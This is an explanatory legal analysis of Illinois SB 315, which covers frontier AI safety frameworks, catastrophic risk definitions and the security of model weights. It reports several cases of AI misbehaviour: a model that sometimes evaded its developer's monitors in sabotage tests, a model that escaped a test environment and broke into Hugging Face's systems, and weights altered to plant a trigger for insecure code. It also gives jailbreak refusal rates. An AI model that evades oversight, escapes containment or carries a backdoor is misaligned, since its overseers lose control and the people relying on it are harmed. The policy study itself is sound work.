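# Safety framework and catastrophic risk disclosure duties under Illinois SB 315

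## What is the Illinois law, whom does it bind, and which risks does it cover?

The Illinois *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315, "the Act") regulates the safety of the most heavily trained general-purpose AI models. It requires the largest companies that build these models to publish a written account of how they manage catastrophic risk, to follow it, and to send the state regular summaries of the risks they find in their own internal use of the models. The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 on May 21, 2026, and the House passed it 110 to 0 on May 27, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in Chicago on July 6, according to Dougherty's news report from the ceremony, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026), though Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026)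 gives July 7. Most of the wording comes from California's SB 53 of 2025. The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but some of its main duties start a year later.

Dougherty reported that the five votes against the bill came from Republican senators and that OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. Its Senate sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, argued that Illinois could not wait for Congress.

### The compute test

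Every duty in the Act depends on a chain of definitions in Section 5. The first is "artificial intelligence", which legislators took from another Illinois statute. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a law firm's summary, gives that definition as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. A foundation model is an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks, so a program that only plays chess is outside the Act however much computing went into it. A frontier model is a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (a hundred trillion trillion steps of arithmetic).

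Nobody counts these steps one by one. A common estimate multiplies three numbers:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts (the Act calls them model weights), and tokens are the word fragments the model learns from. The formula multiplies by 6 because each parameter takes part in about six operations for each token. A model with 10^12 parameters and 2×10^13 training tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^12 × 2×10^13 = 1.2×10^26 operations, just over the threshold. But *mixture-of-experts* models activate only some of their parameters for any one token, and *Thomson* (2026), a technical report that applies the same formula to such a model, counts only the active ones. If the model in the example activated a tenth of its parameters for each token, its total would be 1.2×10^25, well below the threshold. The largest model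 in that report took about 4.6×10^23 operations, roughly a two-hundredth of the Illinois threshold.

The total also includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material modifications, so a model that took 0.9×10^26 operations in its first run and 0.2×10^26 in reinforcement learning is a frontier model. The original training run counts even when a company adapts somebody else's model, at least on a literal reading, because the Illinois General Assembly did not specify that the same company must have carried it out. A small firm that lightly fine-tunes a downloaded model trained with 1.2×10^26 operations would then have a frontier model of its own. It is less clear whether the firm has also "trained" one, which would make it a frontier developer.

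President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, also used 10^26 operations as a trigger for reporting, and the European Union's AI Act uses 10^25. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls such a threshold a simple but imperfect decision rule, because most risks vary continuously, with no sharp cutoff. A computing threshold is attractive because a developer can measure computing before anyone knows what the model can do.

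The drawback is that training compute can be a poor measure of capability. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that existing thresholds ignore the computing a model uses when it runs. It estimates that an ability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass might require only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or samples many answers. The Illinois definition also ignores this computing, so a model trained with 10^24 operations is outside the Act, whatever it can do.

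### The revenue test, and who meets both

A frontier developer is any person who trains or starts training a frontier model, so a company can qualify before its model is finished. "Person" covers individuals, companies and other nongovernmental organizations, but not government laboratories. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

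Affiliates are companies under common control, directly or through intermediaries. The revenue need not come from AI, so a small laboratory owned by a large retailer would qualify as a large frontier developer because of the retailer's sales. Investment is not revenue, so a start-up that has raised $5 billion from investors and sold almost nothing would be a frontier developer but not a large one, and would have lighter duties. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a company that first passes $500 million during 2027 becomes a large frontier developer in January 2028.

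Surprisingly little in the Act ties its duties to Illinois. Only Section 18, which requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement, refers to developing, deploying or operating a model "in whole or in part in this State". Latham & Watkins apply that condition to the whole Act. The choice between these readings makes little difference to a company that sells an AI service nationwide.

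Illinois will publish a list of the large frontier developers that file statements, but filing does not start until January 2027. Until then, only outside estimates indicate which companies qualify, and these are more certain for some companies than for others.

xAI has the clearest case on computing. The research group Epoch AI put its Grok-3 model at 4.6×10^26 operations, working from the training time and the available hardware. A run of this size is expensive: Epoch AI estimated the cost of training the next model, Grok 4, at about $490 million. The United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, named xAI and OpenAI as developers caught by the same pair of tests in California.

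Epoch AI estimated 1.5×10^26 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, but labelled the estimate speculative and gave a likely range of half to twice the threshold. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* lists Anthropic and OpenAI among the covered firms that earn more than $500 million. The Illinois Senate Democrats' office gave Claude and ChatGPT as examples of the models the law is aimed at.

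Some of OpenAI's best-known models may never have been frontier models under the law. Epoch AI estimated GPT-4.5's training compute at 6.4×10^25 operations, below the law's threshold. It later concluded that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, but expected GPT-6 to take more than either. A single model over the threshold makes a company a frontier developer, however, and few observers doubt that OpenAI is covered. McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight*, another law firm's note, lists it as likely to be affected, along with Anthropic and Google.

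The think tank Brookings counted five to eight companies under California's identical tests, adding Meta and Microsoft to those named above. Both clearly meet the revenue test, but the evidence that they meet the computing test is weaker. Epoch AI's list, which dates from about mid-2025, has no Microsoft model, and its largest Meta model stood at 5.2×10^25 while still in training. Brookings also wrote that no current model meets the computing threshold, which it placed several orders of magnitude above existing training runs. The Grok-3 estimate contradicts this and is the better evidence.

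The number of covered models will grow because the compute threshold is fixed while training runs are getting larger. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 (10 in its low scenario, 80 in its high one) and more than 200 by 2030. As that happens, keeping small companies out of the heavier duties will depend increasingly on the revenue test.

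### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The Illinois General Assembly defined catastrophic risk narrowly. The risk must be "foreseeable and material" and must come from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. That activity must threaten to contribute materially to harm of a certain size, the harm must come from a single incident, and the model must be doing one of three things in that incident. The word "storage" brings in an unreleased model kept on a company's servers. The Act sets no numerical threshold for "foreseeable and material," so the developer has to judge how likely a risk must be to qualify.

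The harm meets the law's threshold if deaths and serious injuries together exceed 50, or if property damage and losses exceed $1 billion. (Dougherty's report mistakenly gives $1 million.) Property may be tangible or intangible, so stolen cryptocurrency could plausibly count. Under Section 25(c), one of the penalty provisions, a fall in the value of equity does not count as property damage. If an attack wrecks $300 million of equipment and the victim's shares then lose $5 billion, only the $300 million counts toward the threshold.

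All of the harm must also arise from one incident, a word the Act does not define. If a model helped thousands of unconnected fraudsters steal a total of $2 billion, the losses would probably not qualify, even though that is twice the threshold.

The model, finally, must be doing one of these things:

- providing expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
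- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evading the control of its developer or user.

For weapons, the definition requires only that the model help a human, but for cyberattacks and the listed crimes the model has to be acting more or less alone. If a skilled hacker directs a model step by step through an attack on a power grid, the attack seems to fall outside the definition however great the damage, so long as the model stays under the hacker's control. This looks like the largest gap in the definition, and it affects the sponsors' case for the law. At the signing, Dougherty reported, the House sponsor Daniel Didech argued that the dangers were already real, citing an AI-inspired mass shooting and the use of AI to attack a municipal water utility.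 A shooting that a chatbot only inspired involves none of the three kinds of conduct. The attack on the utility would qualify only if the AI had run it without meaningful supervision or had escaped control, and if the risk was one of harm on the required scale.

Three exclusions narrow the definition further. It excludes risk from information that is already public in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, so a developer cannot rely on a rival's chatbot giving the same answer. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, which would include lawful military use, and harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

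Suppose a developer's tests find that its new model can guide an untrained person through making a nerve agent, correcting mistakes that no public source explains, and that a single release of the agent could injure hundreds of people. That is a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has misused the model yet.

Suppose a chatbot gives bad advice about drug doses and 200 people are seriously hurt over a year. The law does not cover this risk, because the injuries come from 200 separate incidents and bad medical advice is not among the listed kinds of conduct.

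A criminal group could tell a model to break into a payment network and let it run for a week, checking on it once a day, while it steals $1.5 billion. Whether the definition covers the risk of such a theft depends on whether a daily check is "meaningful" supervision, which would exclude it. The Act does not specify how much supervision is meaningful, or whether a criminal's supervision counts at all.

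### Critical safety incidents

Catastrophic risk concerns what might happen. For events that have already happened the Act uses another term, critical safety incident, and lists four:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out without authorization, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
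- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The theft of model weights or the loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident if it injures even one person. Without an injury, even the theft of a complete model does not count unless it fits another item on the law's list of incidents. Deception by a model can count without an injury, but not when it occurs in a test designed to elicit it.

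### The duties in outline

The safety framework, the Act's central document, began as a voluntary practice. Companies wrote down in advance which capabilities would make a model dangerous, how they would test for them and what they would do if they found them. Governments encouraged this, notably through the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) recounts that those commitments defined frontier AI by comparison with the most advanced existing models. That threshold changes as models advance, while the Illinois threshold is fixed. Brookings describes California's SB 53 as the law that turned this self-regulation into duties with penalties.

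In Illinois, every frontier developer must:

- publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, that is, makes it available to third parties for purposes other than research or evaluation;
- report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, and alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger;
- make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk;
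- let employees who work on these risks report dangers and violations without retaliation.

A large frontier developer must also:

- write, publish and follow a framework, from January 1, 2028;
- include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments in its transparency reports;
- send the state internal-use summaries, which cover the catastrophic risks of its own use of its models;
- have an independent auditor check its compliance every year, from 2028;
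- file a disclosure statement identifying itself, its main owners and its contacts, from January 1, 2027;
- give employees an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns.

Most of these filings go to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security (the Agency). The Agency sets up the reporting channels with the Attorney General, reviews incident reports, and charges large frontier developers for the cost of running the scheme. From 2029, it must also send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymized incident data. It can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement, but only the Attorney General can sue for the larger penalties. The Agency cannot approve or reject a framework, or block a model's release because it finds the risks too high.

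## What must the safety framework contain?

Section 10(a) of the Act sets out four things a large frontier developer must do with its framework and ten topics the framework must cover. The Act defines the framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A technical protocol might be a test of whether a model can break into computers, and an organizational protocol might be a rule on who can approve a release.

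### Write, implement, comply with, publish

The first verb is "write". A laboratory with excellent tests and no document describing them would violate the Act.

"Implement" and "comply with" overlap but cover different failures. Suppose a framework promises that a safety committee will review every frontier model before release. A company that never sets up the committee has failed to implement its framework. If it sets up the committee but skips the review for one release, it has implemented the framework but not complied with it. The penalties section lists only the failure to comply. That probably matters little, since a company without the committee would also fail to comply the first time it released a frontier model.

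The developer must also publish the framework "clearly and conspicuously" on its website, which lets outsiders compare the developer's promises with its conduct. Section 10(f) separately forbids materially false or misleading statements about how the developer implements or follows its framework. A developer that stopped following its framework while telling customers otherwise would therefore violate both the duty to follow it and the ban on misleading statements.

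The duty to comply with the framework adds the most, because without it a company could publish a safety framework and ignore it, as long as it did not lie about doing so.

### The ten topics

The framework must apply to the developer's frontier models and describe how the developer "approaches" each of these:

1. incorporating national standards, international standards and the best practices on which the industry agrees;
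2. setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and assessing whether a model has reached them;
3. applying mitigations (safeguards that reduce a risk) in response to those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and the adequacy of the mitigations when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and to check whether the mitigations work;
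6. revisiting and updating the framework;
7. protecting unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer, by insiders as well as outsiders;
8. identifying critical safety incidents and responding to them;
9. running the internal governance that makes sure all of this happens;
10. assessing and managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

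California's SB 53 has nearly the same list, so the frameworks that companies have written for California show what such descriptions look like. OpenAI published one, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026. OpenAI also wrote it to satisfy the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so it covers large-scale manipulation of people, a risk outside the Illinois definition.

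The Act does not name any standard for the first topic. OpenAI writes that sources including ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards agency, inform its approach. That is weaker than a promise to meet them. If Congress or a federal agency adopted a demanding national standard, the Act would require an Illinois developer to describe how it incorporates that standard, but not to reach any particular level.

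The third parties in topic 5 test models and safeguards. A company must also hire an independent auditor to check whether it obeys Section 10. The Act only requires the company to describe its approach to outside testing, and OpenAI writes loosely that it "may solicit" input from external experts.

Under Topic 6, the developer must state what triggers an update and how it decides that a changed model is "substantially modified". A substantially modified model needs a new transparency report, so the developer in effect writes the test for when it must produce one.

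OpenAI summarizes a separate plan for responding to incidents. A warning may come from automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press. Staff then judge how severe the event is, look for its root cause and work out whether any law requires a report. On governance, OpenAI names the legal entity responsible for compliance in the United States and refers readers to an appendix of another document for more detail. Both descriptions cover the topic, but an outsider could not learn much from them about whether the arrangements are any good.

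The last topic is broader than OpenAI's text. The Act covers all catastrophic risk from internal use and gives a model's circumvention of oversight as one example. OpenAI applies its framework to models it has deployed externally and, for the risk of circumvention, "in some cases" to internal ones. On a literal reading, an internal model that employees could misuse to design a weapon would fall under the Act's topic but outside OpenAI's scope. OpenAI does have good reason to take circumvention seriously. Its *Safety overview* (2026) of GPT-6 Astra reports that in adversarial tests the model could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage.

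None of the ten topics deals directly with training. Topic 4 ties the developer's review to decisions to release a model or use it extensively within the company, and a company can train and test a model for months before it makes either decision. It also has some freedom to decide what counts as extensive use, because the Act does not define "extensively". *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, had asked California to amend that law to expand its safeguards. Among other changes, OpenAI suggested monitoring models for signs of serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to *OpenAI一改此前立场，呼吁加州强化AI安全法案* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese technology news report. A month earlier, OpenAI had admitted that one of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging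 Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### One threshold, from test to release

Topics 2, 3 and 4 form a single procedure. The developer sets a capability threshold and tests each model against it. If a model crosses the threshold, the developer applies mitigations and reviews whether they are enough before releasing the model or using it extensively internally. OpenAI's threshold for hacking is a useful example because in 2026 a model reached a level of ability that OpenAI describes in almost the same words as the threshold.

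OpenAI divides what it calls cyber offense into three tiers. A Tier 1 model gives roughly the help that public sources would, or some technical assistance with known methods of attack. A Tier 2 model lets small groups do much more than they otherwise could, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model reaches Tier 3 if it meets either of two conditions:

- with suitable tools, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, and write working attacks that exploit them, with no human intervening;
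- given only a broad goal, it can plan a new kind of attack on well-defended targets and carry it out from beginning to end.

Security researchers call an attack on a previously unknown flaw a *zero-day exploit*, because the software's maker has had no days to fix it.

OpenAI first runs automated tests to find out which tier a model belongs to. These tests measure something close to the dangerous ability, and staff decide in advance which scores would suggest that a model has reached a new tier. Some tests can rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, but none can prove by itself that it has. OpenAI therefore also considers other evidence, such as attempts by human experts to draw out the dangerous behavior, and then makes what it calls a "holistic judgment". If it cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it may treat the model as having crossed it, and it says it has done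 this before.

If the risk remaining after safeguards exceeds "acceptable" levels, OpenAI does not deploy the model until further measures have reduced the risk. OpenAI gives no number for an acceptable level, and its section on mitigations does not list specific safeguards for Tier 3.

For the review, OpenAI writes down why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what would make that judgment wrong. It draws on outside experts "as available and appropriate" and on recommendations from its Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders.

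Astra went through a procedure of this kind. In early August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached the highest level of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, concluded that it had. Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was worried that Astra might have seen the answers during training, so it built a second version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. During this test, Astra found and used two further flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also built an attack that ran commands on a computer once the browser opened a web page, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of a well-defended operating system.

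OpenAI then described its safeguards, which included training Astra to refuse forbidden hacking requests. Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions), compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Automated monitors could also stop suspicious activity, and only a small group of testers would get the most advanced hacking abilities at first. For its own staff, OpenAI added stricter isolation and an alignment test that can block a model from internal use. It judged the safeguards sufficient and released Astra on September 3.

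Even if the Act's framework duty had been in force, OpenAI would have made all of these judgments itself. Section 10 does not specify whether refusing 91.5 percent of jailbreaks is enough, or how good the monitors must be to make up for the remaining 8.5 percent.

OpenAI declared the threshold crossed under its older, voluntary *Preparedness Framework*, not its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The older document's highest level for hacking, "Critical", has nearly the same definition as Tier 3, but its requirements are stricter. A Critical model needs sufficient safeguards while it is still in development, whatever the plans for release. The newer document sets firm requirements only for deployment, and adds that a model with acceptable risk "may be approved" for further development and internal use "where applicable". OpenAI designates the newer document as its framework under SB 53. If that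 designation settles the matter, the duty to comply does not cover the stricter promise, which stays voluntary.

I would not be certain that it does settle the matter.

The Act defines a framework by its content, not its title, and OpenAI writes that the two documents "together describe" its practices, so an attorney general could argue that both are binding. Either way, the ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk covers both. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has alleged that OpenAI never gave its models the risk tiers that the newer document promises. OpenAI is "confident" that it complies with SB 53 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

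### The absence of a minimum standard

The key word in Section 10(a) is "approaches", because it leaves the developer to choose its own. The Act sets no threshold, test or mitigation, and it does not require a framework to be reasonable or effective. Topic 4 mentions "adequacy", but there the developer reviews the adequacy of its own mitigations. The Act does, however, make the developer's own text binding. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Forlini that under the same rule in California, companies choose the rules and then have to follow them.

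California legislators tried a stricter approach in 2024 with SB 1047, which would have required developers to implement reasonable safeguards and prohibited the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine bills, codes and proposals by the think tank CSIS, found that the strictest state bills failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. It also observed that companies prefer flexible frameworks that leave decisions to them. Jonathan Iwry of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton Accountable AI Lab similarly described the Illinois bill as an incremental step that lawmakers thought they could pass, in a Capitol News Illinois story carried by CNHI.

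The most direct criticism comes from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), writing about the same wording in SB 53. It objected that a company could announce that it does "essentially nothing" about these risks because it does not consider them important. A company could also drop any commitment by publishing a new version of its policy. And if it found a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already on the market, the law would not require it to reduce that risk.

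The first objection goes a little too far, at least for Illinois, because a page announcing that the company does nothing would arguably not be a framework. The law defines a framework as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks and requires it to address all ten topics. The Attorney General can seek a penalty for failure to publish a "compliant document". But a company could do very little and still meet the definition. It could set its only threshold so high that no model would reach it for years, run one inexpensive test, and promise to consider safeguards if a model ever passed the threshold.

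ARI's second objection is stronger. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but it needs nobody's permission, so it can weaken its promises. Companies do revise these documents under pressure. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* in August, as Astra neared the threshold for hacking. This does not show that OpenAI weakened anything, but it does show that a company can change a limit that its own model is approaching.

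The third objection is correct that no provision of the Act directly orders a developer to reduce a risk it has found. But it omits the developer's duty to comply with its own framework, which makes any safeguard promised there compulsory.

This gives companies an incentive to promise less, and a cautious lawyer would advise them to, because exact promises are easier to break. Suppose one company writes that it will not release any model that scores above 50 percent on a certain hacking test until an outside laboratory has confirmed its safeguards. Another writes that it takes appropriate steps, where practicable, to address serious cyber risks. Both then release a model that scores 55 percent, with no outside check. The first company has plainly broken its framework. The Attorney General would struggle to show that the second has broken its own, although its customers and the public are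 no safer.

In the discussion under tlevin's *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an online guide to the California statute, one commenter argued that the ban on misleading statements gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. tlevin replied that companies cannot stay silent, because they must publish a framework and summaries of their assessments, and that the law probably requires enough detail for the ban to do more good than harm. The law firm ZwillGen also reads SB 53 as requiring detail that some existing safety documents may lack.

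The Illinois text gives these readers some support, mostly on which subjects a framework must cover. A developer cannot leave out internal use or withhold its criteria for updating the framework. The text is much less clear about how thoroughly a developer must address each subject. OpenAI's sentence about outside experts mentions those it might consult but does not commit it to consulting any of them.

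Defenders of the approach start from how little is known about which rules would work. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench ineffective policies, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. On this account, SB 53 responds by letting companies design their own risk management, since they have much of the expertise, and making them disclose the evidence behind it so that governments can check their claims and write better rules later. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey similarly argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

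Astra's tests support them on detailed rules. If a legislature had written ExploitBench into law as the measure of dangerous hacking ability, the test could not have distinguished Astra, which got a perfect score, from any stronger successor. OpenAI also already doubted that the result was clean. The company replaced the test on its own, but a legislature would have had to pass an amendment. The Act's own fixed computing threshold has a similar weakness.

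The argument is weaker against a general standard. A duty to take reasonable precautions contains no benchmark that can go out of date, and courts have long applied such duties to new technologies. SB 1047 took this approach, and ARI pointed to the version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature first passed, which also required reasonable safeguards. The stronger objection to a reasonableness standard is uncertainty, because a company might learn what it should have done only after a disaster, from a judge with no background in AI. ARI's other proposal, a federal agency with the power to set and revise standards, would give companies more guidance, but only if the agency had enough expertise to keep up.

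Defenders also rely on publication, which lets researchers, journalists and rival companies judge a framework that no official has to approve. The Midas Project's complaint may or may not prove correct, but the group could compare OpenAI's promised tiers with its model reports because both were public. However, outsiders can check an exact promise far more easily than a "holistic judgment", and developers may redact trade secrets and security details. Readers who conclude that a framework is weak can embarrass the company but cannot make it write a better one.

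Both sides can cite *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Ziosi and co-authors trace the "trust but verify" approach to it. ARI quotes its warning that, as the history of the tobacco industry showed, transparency alone is not enough and companies' claims need independent verification. Illinois legislators responded to that warning by requiring audits, but an auditor can truthfully report that a company complied with a weak framework. According to CNHI, Ninia Linero of the industry group TechNet raised a different objection, telling legislators that without national standards private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations".

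Iwry called the bill a positive development but asked whether laws like it would lead to stronger ones or make a modest baseline the long-term norm. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) likewise judged SB 53 "foundational but limited" and questioned whether disclosure-based regulation adequately addresses catastrophic risk.

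Ziosi and co-authors treat the level of detail in frameworks as a choice California still has to make as it implements SB 53. It is unclear who would make that choice in Illinois. The Act does not expressly empower the Agency to specify how detailed a framework must be, so the first ruling may come from a court, if the Attorney General sues a developer, arguing that its framework is too thin to be a "compliant document".

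## What does the cybersecurity part of the framework require?

Topic 7 is the only one of the framework's ten topics that covers cybersecurity. A large frontier developer must describe its practices for securing "unreleased model weights" from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". As with the other topics, the developer chooses the practices and must then follow what it has written.

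### Why the weights need protection

Someone who steals a frontier model's weights avoids the very expensive training and pays only to run the model, which is cheap. RAND (2024), a research organization, interviewed 32 experts for its report on securing model weights. It cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure of calculations that the weights fit into, but might be able to work that out from the weights.

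Someone who steals a model also escapes the developer's supervision. The monitors and access limits that OpenAI put around Astra work only while OpenAI runs the model. A developer also cannot recall a copy once it is circulating. RAND counted one case, and perhaps two, in which a leading model had already leaked this way.

Weights are also easier to guard than most of a laboratory's secrets, because they are so large. An engineer can memorize a model's architecture, but the weights of a model with 10^12 parameters, stored at two bytes each, fill 2 terabytes. If the developer limits traffic out of the computers holding them to one gigabyte an hour, copying them all takes 2,000 hours, or nearly 12 weeks, and somebody may notice in that time.

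Topic 7 covers several kinds of attack that need different defenses. A thief copies the weights and leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice the theft. Limits on outgoing traffic help against theft but do nothing against tampering, in which an attacker changes the weights without removing them. The attacker might train the model to write insecure code whenever it sees a certain phrase, and the developer would then supply the altered model to its customers. A developer can catch this by checking that the weights it is running are identical to the ones it tested.

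An insider may not need to break in to steal a model's weights. An engineer who is allowed to load the weights for an experiment could take a copy home without permission, and a firewall facing the internet would not prevent that. The usual defenses are to let fewer people read the weights, require a second person's approval to copy them, and keep a log of access.

### What "unreleased" means

SB 315 defines "model weight" but not "unreleased". "Unreleased" could mean only the weights of models the developer has not launched yet, or any weights the developer has never made public, including those of a model that customers use through a website without receiving a copy.

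The two readings give the same result for many models. Both cover models that are still in training or that only the developer's staff use, and both exclude models whose weights anyone can download because, as RAND points out, securing particular copies of them no longer has any value.

The readings differ for models sold as an online service, which is how the most advanced ones are usually sold. On the narrow reading, a framework could describe only how the company protects a model before launch, although the weights are the same afterwards and just as useful to a thief. Launch may even make the weights harder to protect, because a commercial service has to be available online, and RAND notes that this limits how far a developer can isolate the model. The narrow reading would also exclude a model that the company has withdrawn from sale but still keeps on its servers.

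The wide reading of "unreleased" fits topic 7 better than the narrow one. "Model weight" is a defined term, so "unreleased" most naturally describes the weights and not the model. The Act also uses "deploy" for making a model available to customers, and legislators who meant undeployed models could have used that word. Specialists in the field also use "release" in the way the wide reading requires. For example, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes closed-weight models as those whose weights "are not publicly released". The best argument for the narrow reading is that the Act requires a transparency report to give the "release date of the frontier model", where "release" plainly means launch.

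Even on the narrow reading, other parts of the Act might fill some of the gap. The Act defines catastrophic risk to include risks from storing and deploying a model, and topic 3 requires the developer to describe its mitigations. Securing the weights would be an obvious mitigation, but only if the company's own assessment found that a stolen copy of a launched model could help someone build a weapon.

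No lawyer or official appears to have addressed the question in print. California's law has the same phrase, and three law firms' summaries repeat it without explanation: Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) and WilmerHale's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* (2025). A summary in the National Law Review includes the definition of model weights but does not explain "unreleased". On the Illinois law, Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) omits the word and refers to practices "to secure the models". That wording is closer to the wide reading, but the firm may have just been shortening the sentence.

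A developer can avoid the question of what "unreleased" means by writing a framework that covers all the weights it has not published. Its duty to comply with its own framework would then apply to all of them.

### What a substantive answer would contain

The Act does not say how secure the weights must be. RAND's report offers the most widely used yardstick, a scale of five security levels (SL1 to SL5) based on the attackers a company could probably stop:

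- SL1: amateurs;
- SL2: professionals making opportunistic attempts;
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders;
- SL4: routine operations by the most capable hacking organizations, such as leading states' intelligence services;
- SL5: those organizations' top-priority operations.

The scale is based on a detailed list of attacks. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, counts 38 distinct ways of getting at the weights. Irregular's chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, which estimates how feasible each attack would be for each class of attacker. RAND also proposes measures for each level. At SL3, for example, these include interfaces that let people use the model but not easily copy its weights.

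A substantive answer to topic 7 would therefore name the attackers the company expects to stop, the models this applies to, and the main measures it relies on. It would also address tampering, since RAND's report covers only theft and copying. The Act allows redactions that protect a developer's cybersecurity, but naming a security level reveals little.

Google DeepMind's safety framework comes fairly close to this. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the framework assigns a security level to each of its thresholds for dangerous capabilities. It calls for level 2 for a model that gives significant help with cyberattacks, or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and recommends level 4 for one that can automate AI research. The assessment praised Google DeepMind for giving its reasons but criticized the promise of security "generally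 aligned with" RAND's levels as vague. Google DeepMind explains in a footnote that it means RAND's goals and principles and not its specific benchmarks, which RAND had warned were not a complete standard.

Google DeepMind's choice of level 2 for hacking is a larger problem. The company says it requires that level because a model capable of hacking might interest "well-resourced state actors", but on RAND's scale, level 2 is not enough to stop a criminal syndicate, let alone a state. The framework does count harm to innovation as a reason against higher levels. It recommends level 4 only if the whole industry adopts it, so an attorney general could hardly sue one company for failing to reach it.

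There is little evidence on which levels companies actually reach. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) stated that no company met SL3. Lisa Thiergart, a security researcher, was somewhat more optimistic in an undated talk, *Security*. She estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and that perhaps a few were working on parts of SL4, but added that nobody states this publicly. Neither source gives measurements, but both imply that a determined intelligence service could probably steal the weights of most frontier models.

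The levels also become harder to meet as attackers improve. Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, warns in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with fewer resources. If so, defenses that could stop a criminal gang in 2024 may not stop the same gang once it has a good hacking model. Nevo proposes a national effort to reach SL5. In May, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. If the industry came to accept that standard as best practice, Illinois frameworks would have to address it under topic 1.

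A developer could probably satisfy topic 7 even by writing that it protects its weights only against amateurs, though that would be alarming to read.

### What topic 7 leaves out

In October 2026, security failures at both OpenAI and Anthropic became public. The framework duty does not start until 2028, so topic 7 applied to neither company. The failures are still useful test cases because both companies said nobody had taken any model weights.

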